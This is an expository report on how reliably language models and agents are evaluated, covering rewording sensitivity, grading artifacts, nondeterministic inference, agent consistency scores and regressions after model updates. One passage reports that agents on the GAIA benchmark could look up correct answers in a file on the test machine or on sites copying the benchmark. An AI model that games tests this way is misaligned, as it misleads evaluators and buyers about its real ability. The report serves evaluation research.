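The tool FormatSpread looks for the best and worst layouts without testing every layout on every example. It spends half of a fixed budget searching for the best and half searching for the worst. With 320 layouts for each of 53 tasks, the median spread between best and worst was 17.1 percentage points for LLaMA-2-70B and 6.4 for GPT-3.5. On the task with the largest spread for each model, it was 88 points for LLaMA-2-70B and 56 for GPT-3.5.

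A spread can only stay the same or grow as the tester adds wordings. Sclar and colleagues estimated that going from 10 layouts to 20 would widen it by at least 5 points on about 17% of tasks. A regulator who set a maximum spread would therefore have to fix the number of wordings too, or developers could pass by testing fewer.

Mizrahi and colleagues (2024) ran a larger study of reworded prompts, with 20 models, 39 tasks and 6.5 million instances. According to Sadrieh's master's thesis, *Prompt-agnostic Language Models* (2026), they found that rewording changed both the models' scores and their rankings.

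Lunardi, Della Mea and colleagues (2025), in *On Robustness and Reliability of Benchmark-Based Evaluation of LLMs*, found much steadier rankings. They tested 34 models on six multiple-choice benchmarks, with five rewordings of each question. Most models scored lower on the reworded questions, and on average a model gave at least two different answers to 15% to 30% of questions, but the order of the models barely changed. The models' average accuracy ranged from 24% to 87%, so modest shifts could not reorder many of them. The researchers also mixed wordings at random across questions, so some of the effects cancelled out. Their result suggests that a buyer can use benchmarks to tell a good model from a poor one, but it gives less assurance to a buyer choosing between two models with similar scores.

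### How grading can create inconsistency

*Flaw or Artifact?* (Hua, Tang and colleagues, 2025) argues that much of the reported sensitivity to rewording comes from the grading. A model might reply "Paris" to one prompt and "The capital is Paris" to another. A program that accepts only an exact match will mark the second reply wrong and record an inconsistency that no user would notice.

In likelihood scoring, the tester compares the probabilities the model assigns to the options, for example to the letters A, B, C and D as the next token, instead of letting it write an answer. If a layout makes the model likely to begin with "The answer is", all four letters will have low probabilities, and the most probable of them may not be the option the model would have chosen in a written answer.

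Hua and colleagues tested seven models on six benchmarks with 12 prompt templates, and compared likelihood scoring and fixed grading rules with grading by another language model, Gemini 2.0 Flash. On school science questions, Gemma-2's accuracy under likelihood scoring ranged from 25% to 90% depending on the template, with a standard deviation of 28 percentage points. When the language model graded the answers, the standard deviation was half a percentage point. Rankings of the four open models also became far more stable. Fixed rules worked well on a mathematics benchmark where the grading program could recognise equivalent expressions, so the problem is limited to crude rules.

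This weakens the early results. Sclar and colleagues scored LLaMA-2 by ranking the probabilities of the options and GPT-3.5 by matching the beginning of its reply. Both reported spreads may be too large, and the difference between them may partly come from the different scoring methods.

Better grading does not remove all of the sensitivity. To check the judge, Hua and colleagues had people grade the answers to 50 questions from each benchmark under all 12 templates. For 73% of the questions, the answers were either all correct or all incorrect, which Hua and colleagues take as evidence that templates hardly matter. For the other 27%, the model was right under some templates and wrong under others. This share was 48% on GPQA Diamond, a set of very hard science questions, but only 12% on SimpleQA, a test of factual knowledge, where the graders assessed GPT-4.1-mini. Faghih and colleagues found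 that this model gets only about 16% of SimpleQA questions right, so most of its stable results there are probably questions it gets wrong under every template.

Averages also hide such changes in the larger study by Faghih and colleagues. They tested 13 models on four benchmarks, let the models answer in their own words and accepted equivalent forms of the same answer. Rewording usually changed accuracy by less than 5 points. On a set of questions about common misconceptions, GPT-3.5's accuracy was half a point higher when they used its most frequent result across the wordings of each question instead of its result on the original wording. But those two results differed for 16% of the questions, and 31% had mixed results across wordings. GPT-4.1 was the strongest model they tested, so these rates may not hold for the best models of late 2026.

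### Two studies of medical questions

*Same Patient, Different Words, Different Diagnosis?* (Alkaeed, Qayyum and colleagues, 2026) tested 16 open models on reworded medical questions. The models had between 1.5 and 8 billion parameters, and some had extra medical training. The researchers took 200 questions from two medical datasets and had GPT-4o-mini rewrite each in ten ways, for example by expanding abbreviations or replacing clinical terms with everyday ones. After checks by entailment models, AI judges and a clinician, 1,761 rewordings remained.

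Depending on the model and dataset, between 7% and 17% of rewordings changed the answer. For 15% to 37% of questions, at least one rewording changed whether the model was right. Reframing the question and switching to everyday language tended to cause the most changes, and medical training did not reliably reduce them.

On the harder dataset, a hospital that chose by consistency alone would have picked a model that was usually wrong. Qwen2.5-1.5B had the lowest worst-case rate, 15%, but got only 29% of the original questions right. A medical version of Qwen3-8B had the highest accuracy, 72%, but also the highest worst-case rate.

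The researchers compressed the models' weights to save memory, which affected the results. On the easier dataset, LLaMA-3.1-8B had a worst-case rate of 20% when compressed and 12% at full precision. Certifying one version would therefore provide little evidence about the other. The study also used likelihood scoring and did not let the models reason before answering, so its figures may overstate how often the models would change a written diagnosis.

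The other medical study, *When Large Language Models Fail in Healthcare* (Alkaeed, 2026), is much weaker. It tested GPT-3.5, Llama 3, BioLlama3, ClinicalBERT and BioBERT on 100 questions from a medical exam dataset. It concludes that accuracy fell from 98–99% to 94–95% when the sentence structure changed. But those figures match its response rate, defined as the share of valid responses. Its other measures cover similarity to a reference answer and whether responses followed formatting instructions. None of them shows how often a model changed its diagnosis. Neither medical study included a leading commercial model of 2026.

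### Results for newer models

*Controlled Reformulation Testing for Logical Consistency in Large Language Models* (Gu and Chen, 2026) tested more recent models, including GPT-5.4, on 350 logic questions, each rewritten in four ways. Some rewrites changed only the style, such as by using the passive voice. Others changed the logical form, such as by turning "if it is raining, the ground is wet" into "if the ground is not wet, it is not raining". Models answered both the original and the passive version correctly in 94% to nearly 100% of cases, depending on the model. Logical rewrites caused most of the failures.

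GPT-5.4 answered 98.9% of the original questions correctly, but got all five versions right for only 86.6% of them. The second score counts any error as an inconsistency, so it would fall below 98.9% even if the rewrites were no harder. If each version had an independent 98.9% chance of being answered correctly, all five would be right about 94.6% of the time. The observed 86.6% is lower, which suggests that the rewrites made the questions harder.

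When Gu and Chen had GPT-5.4 reason at length before answering, it failed on different questions, but its overall score stayed at 86.6%, so a regulator who looked only at that score would have seen no change. Its score on stacked negatives rose from 50% to 94%, while its score on questions about "all" and "some" fell from 92% to 20% because it kept answering that the matter could not be determined.

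Most of the other recent results come from small checks within studies of other topics. In *How Does Thinking Mode Change LLM Moral Judgments?* (2026), five models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, each gave the same moral verdict on both wordings in nine or ten out of ten pairs. With so few pairs, the true rates could differ by about 20 percentage points. *When Protection Overrides Consequences* (2026) used 262 reworded dilemmas, such as whether to move a dog or a watercolour out of the rain first, and found no statistically reliable shift in four models' choices on average, though individual answers could have changed without moving the average.

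In *Global Automation Atlas* (2026), Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite rated 1,000 work tasks under three rewordings of its instructions. For 99.8% of the tasks, the ratings were within one level of each other, although the exact level was less stable. A one-level difference might be harmless in a survey of the economy, but not if that level decided whether someone received a benefit.

*Semantic repeatability and reproducibility of GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Flash* (2026) reports average similarity scores of 0.93 to 0.97 out of 1 for answers about bird flu, both across repeats of the same prompt and across five rewordings. But answers with high similarity scores can still disagree. Alkaeed and colleagues note that some similarity measures rate "patient has chest pain" and "patient denies chest pain" as highly similar.

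Newer models can still be sensitive to wording in open-ended tasks. *AlienBench* (2026) asked models to invent alien creatures and scored how unusual the results were. The average score for Claude Opus 5.5 ranged from 3.80 to 6.57 across six wordings. Variety is welcome in creative work, but a large shift in the average shows that the wording affected the model's answers.

Together, these results suggest that recent models cope well with ordinary rewording of short questions that have a definite answer. The tests are too small and too different from one another to support a single failure rate, and none of them covers agents.

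### Training models to be consistent

Developers can train a model to give the same answer to different wordings of a question. *Flip-Flop Consistency* (Hejabi, Rahmati and colleagues, 2025) describes a way to do this without knowing the correct answers. The method puts several wordings of a question to the model and finds the answer it gives to more than half of them. It then trains the model to give that answer to every wording. Where a wording produced a different answer or a low-confidence one, the training also moves the model's probabilities towards those for wordings that produced the majority answer with high confidence. If no answer has a majority, the method skips the question.

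Across 11 datasets, the method raised agreement by 11.6% on average. The models' F1 score, a measure of accuracy, rose by 8.9% on average and improved on nine of the datasets. This makes sense if the majority answer is usually right. In the invented table above, the majority answer is correct for every question, so perfect training would raise accuracy from 80% to 100%. But if the chatbot had answered question 5 correctly in only one wording out of three, the same training would teach it to answer that question wrongly in all three.

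Choi (2025), in *RoParQ*, instead trains models to restate a question, paraphrase it and check that the answer stays the same. To measure the effect, Choi introduces an index called XParaCon:

XParaCon = −log₂ [ (1/n) Σᵢ σᵢ ]

Here n is the number of questions, and σᵢ is the standard deviation of the model's accuracy across three wordings of question i. The model answers each wording eight times, with the options in a different order each time, so its accuracy on a wording can fall between 0 and 1. Higher scores mean more consistency, and a rise of one point means the average σᵢ has halved.

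After training, Llama-3.1-8B's consistency score on mathematics questions rose from 1.92 to 2.32, meaning the average deviation fell from about 0.26 to 0.20, but its accuracy fell from 73.8% to 68.5%. Mistral-7B became more accurate at mathematics but slightly less consistent, and Qwen3-4B became both more accurate and more consistent. The benchmark contains only questions on which Llama-3.1-8B had been inconsistent, so these figures do not measure how often the models are inconsistent on ordinary questions.

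Sadrieh examined why such training is difficult and found that no wording was best for every question. On average, 54% of the variation in results on individual examples came from how the wording interacted with the particular example. A regulator therefore could not solve the problem by publishing one approved phrasing for requests.

Training on several wordings at once also produces conflicting adjustments to the model's weights. For 57% of the trained weights, at least two wordings produced adjustments in opposite directions, and averaging the adjustments cancelled about a fifth of their size. One of Sadrieh's methods drops the smallest adjustments, finds the direction in which most wordings move each weight, and averages only the adjustments in that direction. When developers retrained all of a model's weights, Sadrieh's methods nearly halved the variation on individual examples with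 little loss of accuracy. Older methods often raised accuracy but did not reliably reduce this variation.

A model can also be consistently wrong without special training. In the study by Lunardi and colleagues, the smaller models that were more consistent tended to be less accurate, while among larger models consistency and accuracy rose together. Six models had almost identical scores of about 24%, the score one would expect if each chose the same option number for every question. A regulator that rewarded agreement alone would rate these models very highly.

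A safer measure is the share of questions that a model gets right in every wording, which Faghih and colleagues call its reliable capability. The chatbot in the invented table scores 40% on this measure, compared with 80% for accuracy. A model loses marks both for answers that change with the wording and for giving the same wrong answer every time. The measure works only for questions with a known answer and, like the spread, depends on how many wordings are tested.

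### Who decides that two wordings mean the same?

A rewording test measures consistency only if the versions are equivalent. If they are not, the test may penalise a model for responding to a real difference. One prompt in *AlienBench* included the detail that the creature had "evolved" on its planet, which could reasonably affect the design. Alkaeed gives "stethoscope" as a replacement for "auscultation", but auscultation means listening to sounds inside the body, and a stethoscope is the instrument a doctor uses to do it.

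Using language models to check rewordings is cheap, but the check is not independent. Faghih and colleagues used GPT-4.1-mini, which was also one of the models they tested, to write the rewordings and judge them. They then had people check about 1,250 pairs of questions, and they report 92% to 98% agreement that the paired questions had the same meaning. That is high enough to show that a 20% rate of changed answers is real, but not to enforce a 2% limit, because faulty rewordings alone could push a model over it.

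Experts can catch errors that software misses and overrule it when it is too strict. In the larger medical study, by Alkaeed and colleagues, AI judges rejected 23 rewordings and a clinician reinstated eight. But the study used only one clinician, so it could not measure how often two doctors would have disagreed.

Some disagreements about whether two wordings are equivalent have no technical answer, because equivalence depends on the system's purpose. A doctor who writes "myocardial infarction" is naming a specific diagnosis, whereas a patient who writes "heart attack" may be guessing. A system that suggests a diagnosis from a fixed set of facts should probably treat the two terms alike, but one that talks to the public might do better to ask the patient what happened.

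Strict checking favours rewordings that stay close to the original, but real users misspell words, leave things out and mention irrelevant details. Faghih and colleagues therefore regard their results as a lower limit on the variation in real use.

A regulator could reduce these problems by deciding before the test which questions count as equivalent. Experts in the field would list what a rewording must not change, as Alkaeed and colleagues did for negation, timing, severity and doses. Several of these experts would approve each pair of questions without seeing any model's answers. Otherwise, a developer whose model gave two different answers could always argue afterwards that the questions were not equivalent.

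## Does a model behave the same way on repeated runs?

A model may give different answers to the same request, so people with identical cases can receive different decisions. Fixing the seed or setting the temperature to zero removes only some of this variation.

### Sampling, rounding and batching

Some of the variation comes from random sampling, which developers add deliberately. If a model picks "approve" 73% of the time and "refuse" 27% of the time, two identical requests will get different answers in about 39% of cases (2 × 0.73 × 0.27). Reusing the random seed prevents this only if the model computes the same probabilities each time, and differences in rounding can change them.

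Computers store most numbers to a limited number of digits. Suppose a computer keeps three digits and has to add 1,000, 4 and 4. If it starts with 1,000 + 4, it rounds 1,004 to 1,000, loses the second 4 in the same way and ends with 1,000. If it adds the two 4s first, it gets 1,008, which it rounds to 1,010. A language model performs a vast number of such additions for every token. Many models use a 16-bit number format called BF16, which stores 1.00012 as exactly 1, as Yuan, Li and colleagues (2025) show in *Give Me FP32 or Give Me Death?*

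A small error usually doesn't change which token scores highest. It matters when two tokens are almost tied. In one of Yuan and colleagues' examples, "know" led "have" by 49.75% to 43.91% in one run, but "have" led by 46.65% to 46.64% in another run, so at temperature zero the two runs continued with different words.

Rounding alone would not make results vary, because a computer that adds the same numbers in the same order gets the same total. In *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, Horace He and the AI company Thinking Machines Lab (2025) multiplied the same two grids of numbers 1,000 times on a graphics processing unit (GPU), the kind of chip that runs most large models, and got the same result every time.

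Batching changes the order of the additions. To save time, a server processes several users' requests together, and its software divides up the additions in a way that is fast for a batch of that size. A request might share a batch with three others at midnight and with thirty at noon, so the server may add its numbers in a different order and round them differently. The number of people using the service can therefore change someone's answer, even though no information passes from one user to another.

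Yuan and colleagues give a somewhat different explanation, that parallel parts of a calculation finish in an unpredictable order. Thinking Machines Lab disputes this explanation because the calculations that generate text rarely include a step whose result depends on which part finishes first. The repeated multiplication supports the Lab's view. Both agree that the underlying problem is rounding combined with a changing order of addition.

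Thinking Machines Lab sent the prompt "Tell me about Richard Feynman" to Qwen3-235B, a large open model, 1,000 times at temperature zero and received 80 different answers. All 1,000 responses were identical for the first 102 tokens. They then differed on Feynman's birthplace, which 992 gave as "Queens, New York" and eight as "New York City". Both are true, so this difference wouldn't matter to a user, but the same mechanism can also produce answers that contradict each other.

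Users of a commercial service can't control how the provider groups their requests. In *Stochastic CHAOS*, Joshi, Aggarwal and colleagues (2026) note that OpenAI lets developers set a seed but promises only "mostly consistent" outputs.

### How much test scores change

Yuan and colleagues tested whether these differences affect accuracy. They ran four models with 7 or 8 billion parameters on mathematics and programming problems at temperature zero, using 12 combinations of GPU type, number of GPUs and batch size.

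The largest effect was on AIME 2024, a mathematics competition. In BF16, the accuracy of DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, a model that reasons at length before answering, had a standard deviation of 9.15 percentage points across the 12 set-ups. The competition has only 30 problems, each worth 3.3 points, so this deviation amounts to about three problems. On MATH500, a larger set of mathematics problems, the same model's accuracy had a standard deviation of 1.04 points.

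Yet the generated texts diverged at some point on more than 90% of the MATH500 problems. Most of these differences evidently had little effect on the overall score, but as with rewording, a steady average can hide answers that switch between right and wrong.

Long reasoning gives a model more chances to reach a near-tie between possible next tokens. On AIME, the two reasoning models' response lengths had an average standard deviation of more than 9,000 tokens across set-ups, compared with about 210 tokens or less for the two models without long reasoning. A customer who pays by the token could therefore face very different bills for the same question.

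Switching to the more precise 32-bit format FP32 reduced the share of MATH500 problems that produced diverging texts to 2.2%. FP32 roughly doubles memory use and running time compared with BF16, so Yuan and colleagues also built LayerCast, which stores weights in 16 bits and converts them to 32 bits for each calculation. LayerCast kept divergence below 3.4% and used 34% less memory than full FP32. Extra digits make rounding less likely to reverse a near-tie, but the order of addition can still vary, so they cannot guarantee identical output.

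Another remedy is to average over many runs. Yuan and colleagues sampled answers at a temperature of 0.7 and averaged 64 runs. Across the set-ups they compared, the standard deviation of each model's AIME accuracy was no more than 0.9 points. A regulator can therefore get a dependable average without special software, but averaging does not help a person who receives only one answer. Yuan and colleagues did not test models with more than 70 billion parameters, which they say might behave differently.

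### Making the output identical

Thinking Machines Lab removed the variation by making the calculations batch-invariant, so the order of addition no longer depends on the size of the batch. Suppose one step adds 1,000 values. Ordinary software might divide them into four groups of 250 when four processors are free, and into a different number of groups at another time. The batch-invariant version always uses groups of 256, with the remaining 232 in the last group. The subtotals and their rounding errors are therefore the same however busy the server is.

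With this method, all 1,000 answers about Feynman were identical, but generating text took longer. A server that normally took 26 seconds to generate 1,000 short texts took 55 seconds with the first version and 42 seconds with an improved one, still about 60% longer than normal. Developers of SGLang, a widely used program for running models, adopted the same approach. LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (2025) reports tests of 50 trials each, in which the normal mode produced up to 18 different outputs and the deterministic mode always produced only one.

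Gond, Kamath and colleagues (2026) object in *LLM-42* that making a whole batch deterministic slows every request, even though only a few users need repeatable output. In their test, a server handling 11 ordinary requests generated 931 tokens per second. When one of the 11 required repeatable output, SGLang's deterministic mode slowed the whole batch to 415 tokens per second.

Their alternative generates text in the ordinary way and checks it afterwards. Once the server has generated a block of perhaps 32 or 64 tokens for a request that needs repeatable output, it recalculates them together. Every check covers the same number of tokens, so it always adds numbers in the same order. The server keeps the tokens before the first mismatch, replaces the mismatched token with the one from the check, discards the rest and continues from there. It sends text to the user only after checking it.

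In the test with 11 requests, the server generated 911 tokens per second with this method, only about 2% below normal speed. In another test, more than half of the requests needed no corrections. Even when every request required repeatable output, the server regenerated at most 11% of the tokens. Gond and colleagues tested only Llama-3.1-8B, a small model, so the overhead could differ for the largest models.

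Selective checking would make repeatable audits affordable, but it is less useful for investigating accidents. A provider that switches it on only for tests will have served most real requests in the ordinary mode, and may be unable to reproduce the response that caused harm. To avoid this, it would have to decide in advance which real requests are worth the extra work. Thinking Machines Lab notes that the same calculation can also give a different result on another GPU or software version, so a provider would need to keep or reconstruct the original set-up to repeat a run.

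### Replay and stability

Replay means running a system again under the recorded conditions and getting the same output, so that an investigator can reproduce an incident. Stability means that small changes do not alter the outcome. A loan program might always approve an application as written but always reject it when someone adds a space after the applicant's name. An investigator could replay both decisions, but the program would be unstable. A chatbot that always recommends the same treatment but words its advice differently on each run is stable, though an investigator could not replay its exact output.

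Batch-invariant arithmetic makes a model give the same output each time it runs the same prompt, but it does little to keep the output stable when the prompt changes slightly. If two tokens are almost equally likely, fixing the order of addition makes the model choose the same one each time. Their probabilities are still close, so changing a few words in the prompt may still change which one it chooses.

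Replaying an agent takes more than repeating its calculations. Hydari and Iqbal (2026), in *The Token Not Taken*, describe each round of an agent's work as a loop:

Sᵣ → Yᵣ → Aᵣ → Oᵣ → Sᵣ₊₁

Here Sᵣ is the situation at round r, including the user's goal, the conversation, the agent's memory, its tools and the state of the outside world. The model writes text Yᵣ, the surrounding software turns it into an action Aᵣ, and the action produces an observation Oᵣ, which becomes part of the next situation. A seed controls only the random choices in the step from Sᵣ to Yᵣ, so a repeated run with the same seed can still differ if a web page or a customer's record has changed.

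Hydari and Iqbal give the example of an agent handling a customer's refund dispute. The agent might ask a question on one run, look up the account on another, and pass the case to a person on a third. To replay a run, an investigator would need the exact prompt, the documents and memories the agent retrieved, its list of tools, and the results those tools returned. Recorded results can replace a live database only while the agent repeats its original actions, because the log contains no results for new ones.

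A complete log shows what the agent did, so replaying the run is most useful for finding out why. An investigator could add a missing refund rule to the prompt, leave everything else unchanged and see whether the agent still makes the mistake. If the output also varied for unrelated reasons, a single comparison would be weak evidence that the missing rule was the cause.

### Does forced repeatability hide a model's real behaviour?

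A language model assigns probabilities to many possible answers. Joshi and colleagues argue that a test that records one fixed answer per prompt therefore misses the others. Suppose a model has a 2% chance of giving a dangerous reply at the sampling temperature its users get. A test at temperature zero may produce the safe reply every time, but a tester who samples 100 replies at the users' temperature has an 87% chance of seeing at least one dangerous reply (1 − 0.98¹⁰⁰).

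Joshi and colleagues report that deterministic tests underestimated rare failures in their experiments. They also found that some methods for solving hard problems became less accurate under deterministic generation, because they rely on generating several different solutions and choosing among them. Determinism can also help an attacker, since a prompt that produces a dangerous reply once will do so every time.

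They would rather ask for two other kinds of reproducibility. The frequencies of different outcomes should stay the same across runs, hardware and batches, and the meaning of the answer should stay the same even if the wording varies.

Joshi and colleagues' objection is a good one against testing each prompt once at temperature zero, but it is much weaker against making the model's arithmetic repeatable, which does not require a temperature of zero. Gond and colleagues describe a sampling method in SGLang that always makes the same choice for the same input and seed. A tester can use 100 seeds at the normal temperature, record the full spread of replies and replay any of them later. In public use, the provider can keep changing the seed so that replies still vary. Joshi and colleagues accept that exact repeatability is valuable for debugging, checking whether software changes have broken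 anything, and some audits.

### Testing agents on whole tasks

Rabanser and colleagues measured how much variation remains when agents attempt complete tasks. They tested 15 models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, released between March 2024 and May 2026, on two benchmarks. They used 165 questions from GAIA, which may require an agent to search the web, read files or run code. The other benchmark, τ-bench, simulates an airline's customer service, where the agent changes bookings and issues refunds. They used only 26 of its 50 airline tasks because earlier researchers had found errors in the other 24.

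Each agent attempted every task five times. GPT-4o wrote five rewordings of each task, imitating the typing errors, abbreviations and sentence fragments of real users. In separate tests, the researchers injected faults such as timeouts and server errors into 20% of the agent's calls to tools and other services, or changed the format of dates and the names of data fields. After finishing a task, the agent rated its confidence from 0 to 100. GPT-4o then checked the logs for broken rules, such as refunding the wrong amount, and judged how serious each violation was.

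The repeated runs can vary for reasons other than rounding and batching. The researchers could not set the temperature of the reasoning models, so those models ran at their default settings, and GAIA tasks can involve live web pages, which may change between runs. The results show how much variation a customer might see, but not what causes it.

### Scoring repeated success

Outcome consistency measures whether an agent keeps getting the same result on the same task. If p̂ is the share of runs that succeed, the variance of those results is p̂(1 − p̂), which is largest, at 0.25, when half the runs succeed. Rabanser and colleagues compare the variance with that maximum:

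consistency = 1 − p̂(1 − p̂) / 0.25 = (2p̂ − 1)²

They then average the scores over all tasks. With five runs, a task can receive only three scores:

| Successes in five runs | Calculation | Outcome consistency |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | (2 × 1 − 1)² | 1 |
| 4 | (2 × 0.8 − 1)² | 0.36 |
| 3 | (2 × 0.6 − 1)² | 0.04 |
| 2 | (2 × 0.4 − 1)² | 0.04 |
| 1 | (2 × 0.2 − 1)² | 0.36 |
| 0 | (2 × 0 − 1)² | 1 |

An agent that fails five times out of five is perfectly consistent, so the consistency score means little without the agent's accuracy. The score is also imprecise with only five runs. If an agent has a 50% chance of succeeding at a task, it will sometimes get four or five matching results by luck, and its average score will be 0.2 instead of 0. An agent that fails a task 5% of the time has a 77% chance of succeeding in all five runs and appearing perfect.

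The first version of Rabanser and colleagues' formula overestimated the variance, by 25% with five runs, according to Princeton University's *AI Agent Reliability Tracker*, the study's online dashboard. As a result, every task with mixed results scored 0, so four successes out of five scored no better than an even split. Four readers independently noticed the mistake, and the final paper uses the corrected formula.

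A related measure, written pass^k, is the chance that an agent succeeds on all of k attempts. If each attempt is independent and succeeds with probability p, then

pass^k = pᵏ

An agent with a 90% success rate would have about a 43% chance (0.9⁸) of completing a task eight times in a row. Developers often report pass@k instead, which is the chance of at least one success in k attempts. For the same agent and eight attempts, that is more than 99.99999% (1 − 0.1⁸). Pass@k is relevant when someone can check several attempts and keep the best, as a programmer might. An airline whose agent issues refunds to eight customers needs to know the chance that all eight attempts succeed.

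The independence assumption affects pass^8. If an agent always succeeds on 90% of tasks and always fails on the rest, its average success rate and average pass^8 are both 90%, because repeating a task never changes the result.

### How consistent the agents were

Rabanser and colleagues found that agents often completed a task on some runs and failed it on others. In the dashboard's main table, outcome consistency ranges from 0.55 to 0.87. Even at 0.87, roughly 14% to 20% of tasks had mixed results, depending on whether those tasks' five runs split three to two or four to one.

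The four most accurate agents in the table also have the four highest outcome scores, between 0.81 and 0.87. But the least accurate agent, which succeeds 17% of the time, scores 0.80, presumably because it fails so consistently. An agent that succeeds about half the time has the lowest score.

The researchers also compared the agents' actions. One measure is based on how often an agent takes each type of action, and another on how many edits would turn one run's sequence of actions into another's. If one run searches, reads and answers, and the next reads, searches and answers, the mix of actions is identical, so the first measure gives 1. Turning one sequence into the other takes two edits out of a possible three, so the second gives 1 − 2/3, or 0.33. Agents generally scored higher on the mix of actions than on their order. A different order may be harmless, but it makes an agent's work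 harder to audit.

Costs varied too, especially on GAIA, and for most models they became less predictable as tasks got harder. Smaller models were often at least as consistent as larger ones, perhaps because larger models have more ways to approach a task.

### Rewordings, faults, confidence and harm

To measure robustness, Rabanser and colleagues divide an agent's accuracy under changed conditions by its normal accuracy, capping the score at 1. An agent that falls from 80% to 72% scores 0.9. Most agents scored close to 1 when the researchers injected faults or changed data formats. Scores varied more when they reworded the instructions, ranging from 0.76 to 0.96 in the dashboard's table. Most leading models lost little accuracy on τ-bench, but several lost a lot on GAIA. Rabanser and colleagues suggest that an agent with a few permitted actions has few ways to go wrong, whereas one searching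 the open web may follow an entirely different path after a slight misunderstanding.

These results extend the evidence on rewording from short questions to agents, but the rewordings were checked less carefully. The researchers describe filtering out badly formatted or very short rewordings, but do not mention people checking that the meaning stayed the same. One of their examples asks for the population of the capital of the country that contains the Eiffel Tower. A reworded version names both France and Paris, which gives away part of the answer.

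The fault test may also have been too easy. In the published procedure, the software retries each faulty call up to three times, with success rates of 30%, 50% and 70%. All three retries fail for 10.5% of faulty calls (0.7 × 0.5 × 0.3), so only about 2% of all calls end in a lasting failure. High scores on this test don't show that an agent could cope with a long outage.

Rabanser and colleagues use "predictability" to mean the quality of an agent's own confidence ratings. Newer models, particularly Claude models, had better calibration, meaning their confidence was closer to their actual success rate. Discrimination, or how well confidence separates successes from failures, improved less reliably. The researchers measure discrimination by pairing each success with each failure and counting how often the success had the higher confidence, so guessing scores 0.5. Scores in the dashboard's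 table range from 0.54 to 0.75, and the most accurate agent has the lowest. A company could not rely on that agent's confidence ratings to decide which results to check, although a separate forecasting program, or assessor, might do better.

The safety score combines how often an agent breaks a rule with how serious the worst problem in each such task is:

safety = 1 − P(violation) × average severity of violations

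The score weights rule violations of low, medium and high severity as 0.25, 0.5 and 1. An agent that breaks a rule in 6% of tasks, with an average severity of 0.5, scores 0.97. Recent models broke fewer rules, and serious violations were rare. Wrong charges and refunds were the most common problem on τ-bench. These findings depend on GPT-4o's judgement, and a score of 0.97 could result from either many minor violations or a few serious ones.

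### Has reliability improved?

Rabanser and colleagues conclude that reliability has improved much more slowly than accuracy. Their overall reliability score, which averages consistency, robustness and the Brier-based score for confidence, rose moderately on τ-bench and hardly at all on GAIA. GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7 were no more reliable on GAIA than the models they replaced.

Accuracy and reliability use different scales, so the contrast between them is less stark than it looks. In the dashboard's table, accuracy runs from 17% to 80% and overall reliability from 0.69 to 0.87. Every agent scores at least 0.84 for robustness, which makes up a third of the reliability total, so that part could not rise much. The gap between the least and most reliable agents is large when measured by distance from a perfect score, which is 0.31 for the least reliable and 0.13 for the most.

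The researchers also had to fix GAIA during the study, after discovering that agents could find the correct answers in a file on the test computer or on websites hosting copies of the benchmark. An agent that looked up the answer every time would have seemed both accurate and consistent. The final results come from a version that blocks both sources.

Rabanser and colleagues ran each benchmark with only one set of software around the model, and another set might give different results. They also warn that a temperature of zero may have made agents look more reliable than they would be at the settings that maximise accuracy. Still, the mixed results on repeated tasks show that one successful demonstration is poor evidence that an agent will succeed again. They suggest that organisations set minimum consistency scores before deployment.

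In late November 2026, the dashboard still listed the same 15 agents, the newest from May. The wider project behind it, Princeton University's *Holistic Agent Leaderboard*, had paused adding new models. The study therefore provides no direct evidence of how consistent the best current agents are.

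## What changes when a model is updated

Developers usually announce a new version of a model with evidence that it scores better than the old one. The new version may still get some cases wrong that the old version got right, which researchers call negative flips. These matter to people who have built their work around the old version, and to any regulator who approved it based on its test results.

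### How a better average can hide new errors

Suppose a tester gives the same 1,000 cases to both versions of a model. The old version gets 800 right and the new one gets 840 right:

| | New version right | New version wrong | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Old version right | 740 | 60 | 800 |
| Old version wrong | 100 | 100 | 200 |
| Total | 840 | 160 | 1,000 |

The new version corrects 100 of the old version's errors but fails on 60 cases that the old version got right. Researchers report the negative flip rate either as a share of all cases, here 6% (60 out of 1,000), or as a share of the cases that the old version got right, here 7.5% (60 out of 800). Existing users want to know the chance that something that used to work will stop working, and the second figure is closer to that. The gap is wider when the old version is less accurate. If it had got only 200 cases right, 60 negative flips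 would still be 6% of all cases but 30% of the cases it got right. A rule that limits the negative flip rate therefore has to specify which rate it limits.

A tester can learn little about flips from the two accuracy scores. On 1,000 cases, a rise from 80% to 84% could come from 40 gains and no negative flips, or from 200 gains and 160 negative flips. To tell which happened, the tester has to run both versions on the same cases and keep the individual results.

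McNemar's test, a standard test for paired results, checks whether an improvement could be luck. It ignores the cases on which both versions succeeded or both failed. If the two versions were equally good, each of the remaining 160 cases would be as likely to be a gain as a loss, so there would be about 80 of each. With b gains and c negative flips, the test computes

χ² = (b − c)² / (b + c) = (100 − 60)² / 160 = 10

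Chance alone produces a value above 3.84 5% of the time, and a value of 10 or more about 0.2% of the time. The test therefore confirms the improvement, although 60 cases got worse. It does not limit how many cases may get worse. An update with 200 gains and 160 negative flips would score 4.4 and also pass.

The test also treats all cases alike. Suppose 100 of the cases are in Spanish and the old version got 80 of them right. If 50 of the 60 negative flips are among these cases, and the new version corrects none of the old version's errors there, accuracy for Spanish speakers would drop from 80% to 30% while the overall result stayed the same.

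Some flips are only variation between runs, which a tester can estimate by running the old version twice.

### Changed behaviour and lost ability

*How Is ChatGPT's Behavior Changing over Time?* (Chen, Zaharia and Zou, 2023) was an early and widely reported check of this kind. It compared the March and June 2023 snapshots of GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, the models behind ChatGPT at the time. GPT-3.5's answers to 27% of opinion-poll questions differed between the two snapshots. When the researchers ran the same snapshot twice, only 2.8% of answers differed for March and 7.0% for June, so randomness explains a small part of the change.

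Averages again hid some of the change. GPT-4's accuracy on US medical licensing questions fell from 86.6% to 82.4%, but 12.2% of its answers changed. Other averages fell much further. Its accuracy in judging whether numbers were prime fell from 84.0% to 51.1%, and the share of its programs that ran and passed their tests without editing fell from 52% to 10%.

Zou said in Scientific American's *Yes, AI Models Can Get Worse over Time* that it was very difficult to tell whether either model was improving or declining in general. Many readers nevertheless took the study as proof that ChatGPT was getting worse.

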